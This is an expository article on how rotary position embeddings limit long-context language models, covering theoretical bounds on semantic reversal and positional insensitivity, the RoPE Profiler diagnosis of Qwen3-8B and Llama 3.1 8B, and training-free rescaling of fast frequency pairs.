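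Whether a pair counts as fast depends on the length of the text. Wu, Du and Peng fitted a practical cutoff to real queries and keys, which is 6.18 radians for Qwen3-8B, just under a full turn. At 32,768 tokens, 40 of the 64 pairs rotate past it, and at 131,072 tokens 47 would if their rotation were not slowed. This boundary is almost the same as the critical dimension, but it marks the pairs that contribute most of the noise. The critical dimension marks the pairs that complete a turn in training, for which a longer text adds no new angles.

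### The context-length bound

The fast pairs' share of the total height, r = U_H/U, links the two requirements. The slow pairs' one-token response has an upper limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/M, so keeping a given response in a longer text requires a larger r. But a larger r also raises the lower bound on the reversal probability. Wu, Du and Peng conclude that there is a length M_max beyond which at least one of two failures must occur:

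p_rev > δ, or g(m) < ζ at every distance

where δ is the share of reversed distances that one is willing to tolerate.

The theorem covers one margin in one head, with the same query and key vectors at every length. It requires RoPE's original frequencies, each lower than the last by a constant ratio, so it does not cover Llama 3.1's rescaled frequencies. It also requires the bell-shaped approximation to hold within a stated error at every length in a finite set, and the lower bound on reversals to start at or below δ and exceed it somewhere in that set. Either failure may still occur in a text shorter than M_max. The bound also does not extend to a whole model, because one of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads could track content while another tracks position.

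The bound is also very loose. With Qwen3-8B's frequencies and the constant used in the proof, the published formula rules out no length below about 100 million tokens unless the required response is more than four fifths of its theoretical maximum. With the fitted cutoff, which the proof does not cover, that limit drops to about five million tokens, where the slowest pair has nearly completed a turn. The theorem therefore can't explain why models fail at 16,000 or 128,000 tokens. It is more useful for providing two quantities that can be computed for any head at any length.

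### A more pessimistic argument

Yufeng Du, who also led the filler experiments, had already made a broader case against RoPE in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026). Du and colleagues prove that the probability of each of two failures approaches 50% as the context grows. In the first, a distant position gets a higher score than a near one. In the second, a key that beats another at one distance loses to it at a different distance. They also prove that the score can stay the same when a key moves or when a different token replaces it. They conclude from their experiments that having many heads and layers does not overcome these limits, and that future models may need new ways of encoding position.

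On this account, raising the base helps a model distinguish tokens but makes it worse at distinguishing positions. Men and colleagues considered only the first effect when they calculated a minimum base for each context length. The second effect is visible in the frequencies, which fall as the base rises. With a base of 10,000, 20 of 64 pairs complete a turn within 100 tokens, compared with only 13 when the base is a million.

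Both theories hold the query and key vectors fixed and treat the distance as random, but they make different assumptions about the waves. Du and colleagues assume for their normal approximation that no single wave dominates and that the frequencies act almost independently. Their estimates of how failure grows with length require still more regular wave heights and compare each key with a hypothetical one that has the same wave heights. Wu, Du and Peng allow any wave heights and compare pairs of keys taken from the running model.

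Wave heights in trained models can be very uneven. In a sample of margins from Qwen3-8B's first layer, pair 51 accounted for 92% of the summed squared heights, and it turns by only 31 degrees over 32,768 tokens. A margin dominated by such a pair can stay positive for much longer than one with evenly spread waves. However, Wu, Du and Peng still have to assume the bell-shaped distribution, which leads them to the same 50% limit once every pair counts as fast. The theories therefore agree about very long texts, but how soon a trained head gets near the limit remains open. Both papers suggest that a full solution will require a different way of encoding position, but the later one also suggests that improvement is possible before then.

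### What position interpolation does to each failure

PI replaces the margin D(m) with D(m/s). Over a text s times longer, the margin goes through the same range of values more slowly. The share of reversed distances therefore stays about the same, while the one-token response shrinks by roughly a factor of s. At s = 8, the fastest pair turns by an eighth of a radian per token instead of one radian. In the two-wave example, the first reversal moves from distance 3 to distance 17, and the largest one-token change falls from 0.96 to 0.12. A third of all distances are still reversed.

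YaRN should avoid most of this problem because it leaves the fast pairs unchanged. It also sharpens attention, but it does so by multiplying both keys' scores by the same factor, which cannot change which key scores higher. Yet Lu and colleagues' YaRN version of Llama 2 did worse on RULER than their PI version. They had fine-tuned both models, and this may have taught the PI model to work with smaller angles, an effect that a comparison of raw scores cannot capture.

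*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, by Xinyi Wu, Siyuan Liu and Ali Jadbabaie, examines which tasks can still be done despite the loss of resolution. A pair with frequency θ can order distances up to π/θ tokens, the distance at which it has rotated half a turn. PI multiplies both this range and the smallest distance the pair can resolve by s. This is a good trade-off if the distances that matter grow with the length of the text.

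To test this, they trained a small attention network on sequences of eight labelled items, each followed by a query with the same label as the fifth item. The network could learn to attend either to the middle of the sequence or a fixed number of tokens back, since both positions held the fifth item. When they then gave it 16 items, it still attended the same number of tokens back without PI, but towards the middle with PI at s = 2. Whether PI helps therefore depends on which of these positions holds the answer.

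Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie gave Llama 2 7B long strings of unrelated arithmetic problems, such as 37 × 4 = 148, with numbers of one to five digits. A longer string contains more problems, but the relevant distances do not grow because each problem is as short as before. The unmodified model did well up to its original length and failed beyond it. PI without further training preserved some accuracy at greater lengths but lowered it across the range, including within the original length. At 16,000 tokens, perplexity on the answers was about 16, worse than the 10 a model would get by treating all ten digits as equally likely. Overall perplexity could still be lower than without PI.

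They argue that ordinary language suits PI better because dependencies in language look similar at different scales. As evidence, they show that the statistical dependence between tokens falls with distance along similar curves when tokenizers with different vocabularies divide the text into coarser or finer units. This supports the claim only indirectly, because dividing the same documents differently does not show that the relevant distances double when a document becomes twice as long.

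### Diagnosing 49 task settings

Wu, Du and Peng built RoPE Profiler to measure both failures during an ordinary benchmark run. It records up to four query tokens from each question and 16 key tokens from the text before it. It then holds those vectors fixed and calculates what their scores would be at every distance up to the length of the prompt, without rerunning the model. The Semantic Score is one minus the average estimated reversal probability, and the Positional Score is the average one-token response. Both use only the 5% of heads in which the fast pairs' share varied most between tasks.

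They applied it to 49 settings, each a task at a particular length or difficulty, from nine benchmark sources that include BABILong, NoLiMa and a newer version of RULER. Because the two scores have different scales, the tool compares ranks. If a setting ranks r_S on the Semantic Score and r_P on the Positional Score, with 1 as the best rank, its index is

w = 1/2 + (r_S − r_P)/96

A high value means reversal is the greater weakness relative to the other settings, and a low value means insensitivity is. The table gives the index in percent for some settings.

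| Task | Length | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-key retrieval, easy version | 8K | 16.7 | 11.5 |
| Rule deduction | 500 | 20.8 | 15.6 |
| Rule deduction | 3K | 51.0 | 42.7 |
| Object counting | 8K | 68.8 | 65.6 |
| Object counting | 16K | 77.1 | 80.2 |
| NoLiMa, one hop | 8K | 50.0 | 70.8 |
| NoLiMa, one hop | 16K | 61.5 | 83.3 |
| Adjacent-element retrieval | 3K | 99.0 | 26.0 |
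| Adjacent-element retrieval | 13K | 97.9 | 39.6 |

Wu, Du and Peng conclude that semantic reversal is the main problem in reasoning tasks and positional insensitivity is the main problem in retrieval tasks. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.66. At 8,000 tokens, three of the four multi-key retrieval settings had a lower index than every BABILong task in both models, which supports the distinction.

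Length has a large effect too. Three reasoning tasks appear at both 500 and 3,000 tokens, and in both models the longer versions were 21 to 36 points further towards reversal. At 500 tokens, all three were among the settings with relatively more insensitivity. NoLiMa ranks closer to the reasoning tasks, although it is a retrieval benchmark; its questions share almost no words with the answers.

The index also measures these failures only indirectly. It is relative, so about half of any set of tasks will lean towards reversal, however rare reversals are. The sampled keys are arbitrary words from the text, and the "preferred" key is whichever scores higher at distance 0, whether or not it matters to the answer. A reversal between two irrelevant words therefore counts as much as one between "France" and "chair".

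### Strengthening and weakening the fast pairs

The diagnosis suggests a remedy that needs no training. Wu, Du and Peng multiplied the fast coordinates of both queries and keys by √α, which multiplies the fast pairs' contribution to the score by α. This changes the height of the waves, whereas PI and YaRN change their speed. They weakened the fast pairs or stopped them from rotating in settings with a high index, and strengthened the fast pairs in the rest. They first changed the 5% of heads used in the diagnosis, then tried 10% of heads in the settings that had not improved.

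The largest gain on Qwen3-8B was on BABILong's object-counting task at 16,000 tokens, where the model has to say how many objects a person is carrying. Removing the fast pairs' contribution raised its score from 1 to 6 correct answers out of 25, a gain of 20 percentage points. The largest gain on Llama 3.1 8B was on adjacent-element retrieval at 3,000 tokens, where the model has to return the item before or after a given one in a list. Its score rose from 0 to 3 correct answers out of 12, a gain of 25 points.

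Typical gains were much smaller. Accuracy improved in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen and 32 for Llama, and the median best gain was about 3 points for Qwen and 4 for Llama. Most settings had 25 questions, so a single answer is worth 4 points. Each gain is also the best of three to seven attempts, chosen on the same questions used to measure it. Even for Qwen's largest gain, five changed answers would all be improvements one time in 32 if gains and losses were equally likely, and the search covered dozens of settings. Wu, Du and Peng describe the search as exploratory and call for testing any chosen setting on separate questions before use.

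Applying the same change to every setting in a group removes most of this selection. The averages below, in percentage points, are calculated from the published results for the first 5% of heads.

| Change to the fast pairs | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation stopped | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| Contribution removed | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Contribution halved | −1.2 | +1.7 |
| Contribution × 1.5 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
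| Contribution × 2 | −0.8 | −20.4 |
| Contribution × 2.5 | −1.0 | −37.3 |

The first three rows cover the settings with a high index (24 for Qwen and 23 for Llama), and the last three cover the others. No single strength produced a large average gain. Doubling the fast pairs' contribution severely hurt Llama's performance, reducing its accuracy on the easy version of multi-key retrieval from 83% to 5%.

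Some gains in the larger samples are more convincing. On 150 questions about the topics of a long conversation, strengthening the fast pairs raised Qwen's score from 58% to 66% and Llama's from 74% to 80%. All three strengths improved Qwen's score, but only the lowest improved Llama's, and doubling the fast pairs' contribution reduced Llama's to 35%.

Removing the fast pairs' contribution did little harm on average, which fits an earlier result. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, analysed three language models and found that the coordinates RoPE rotates through wide angles did not help the models answer questions about long texts.

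The exception is adjacent-element retrieval, the task that most clearly needs the fast pairs. For Qwen, the index put it among the settings most prone to reversal, so Wu, Du and Peng weakened those pairs. At 3,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 50% to between 25% and 33%. Removing the fast pairs' contribution raised Qwen's average by only 0.1 points, but would have raised it by 2.9 if the three lengths of this task were excluded. The drop supports the theory that fast rotation separates neighbouring positions, though each length had only 12 questions. It is also evidence against using the index to choose a treatment. Wu, Du and Peng didn't try the opposite change in any setting, so their experiments can't show that the diagnosis chooses the better direction more often than chance.
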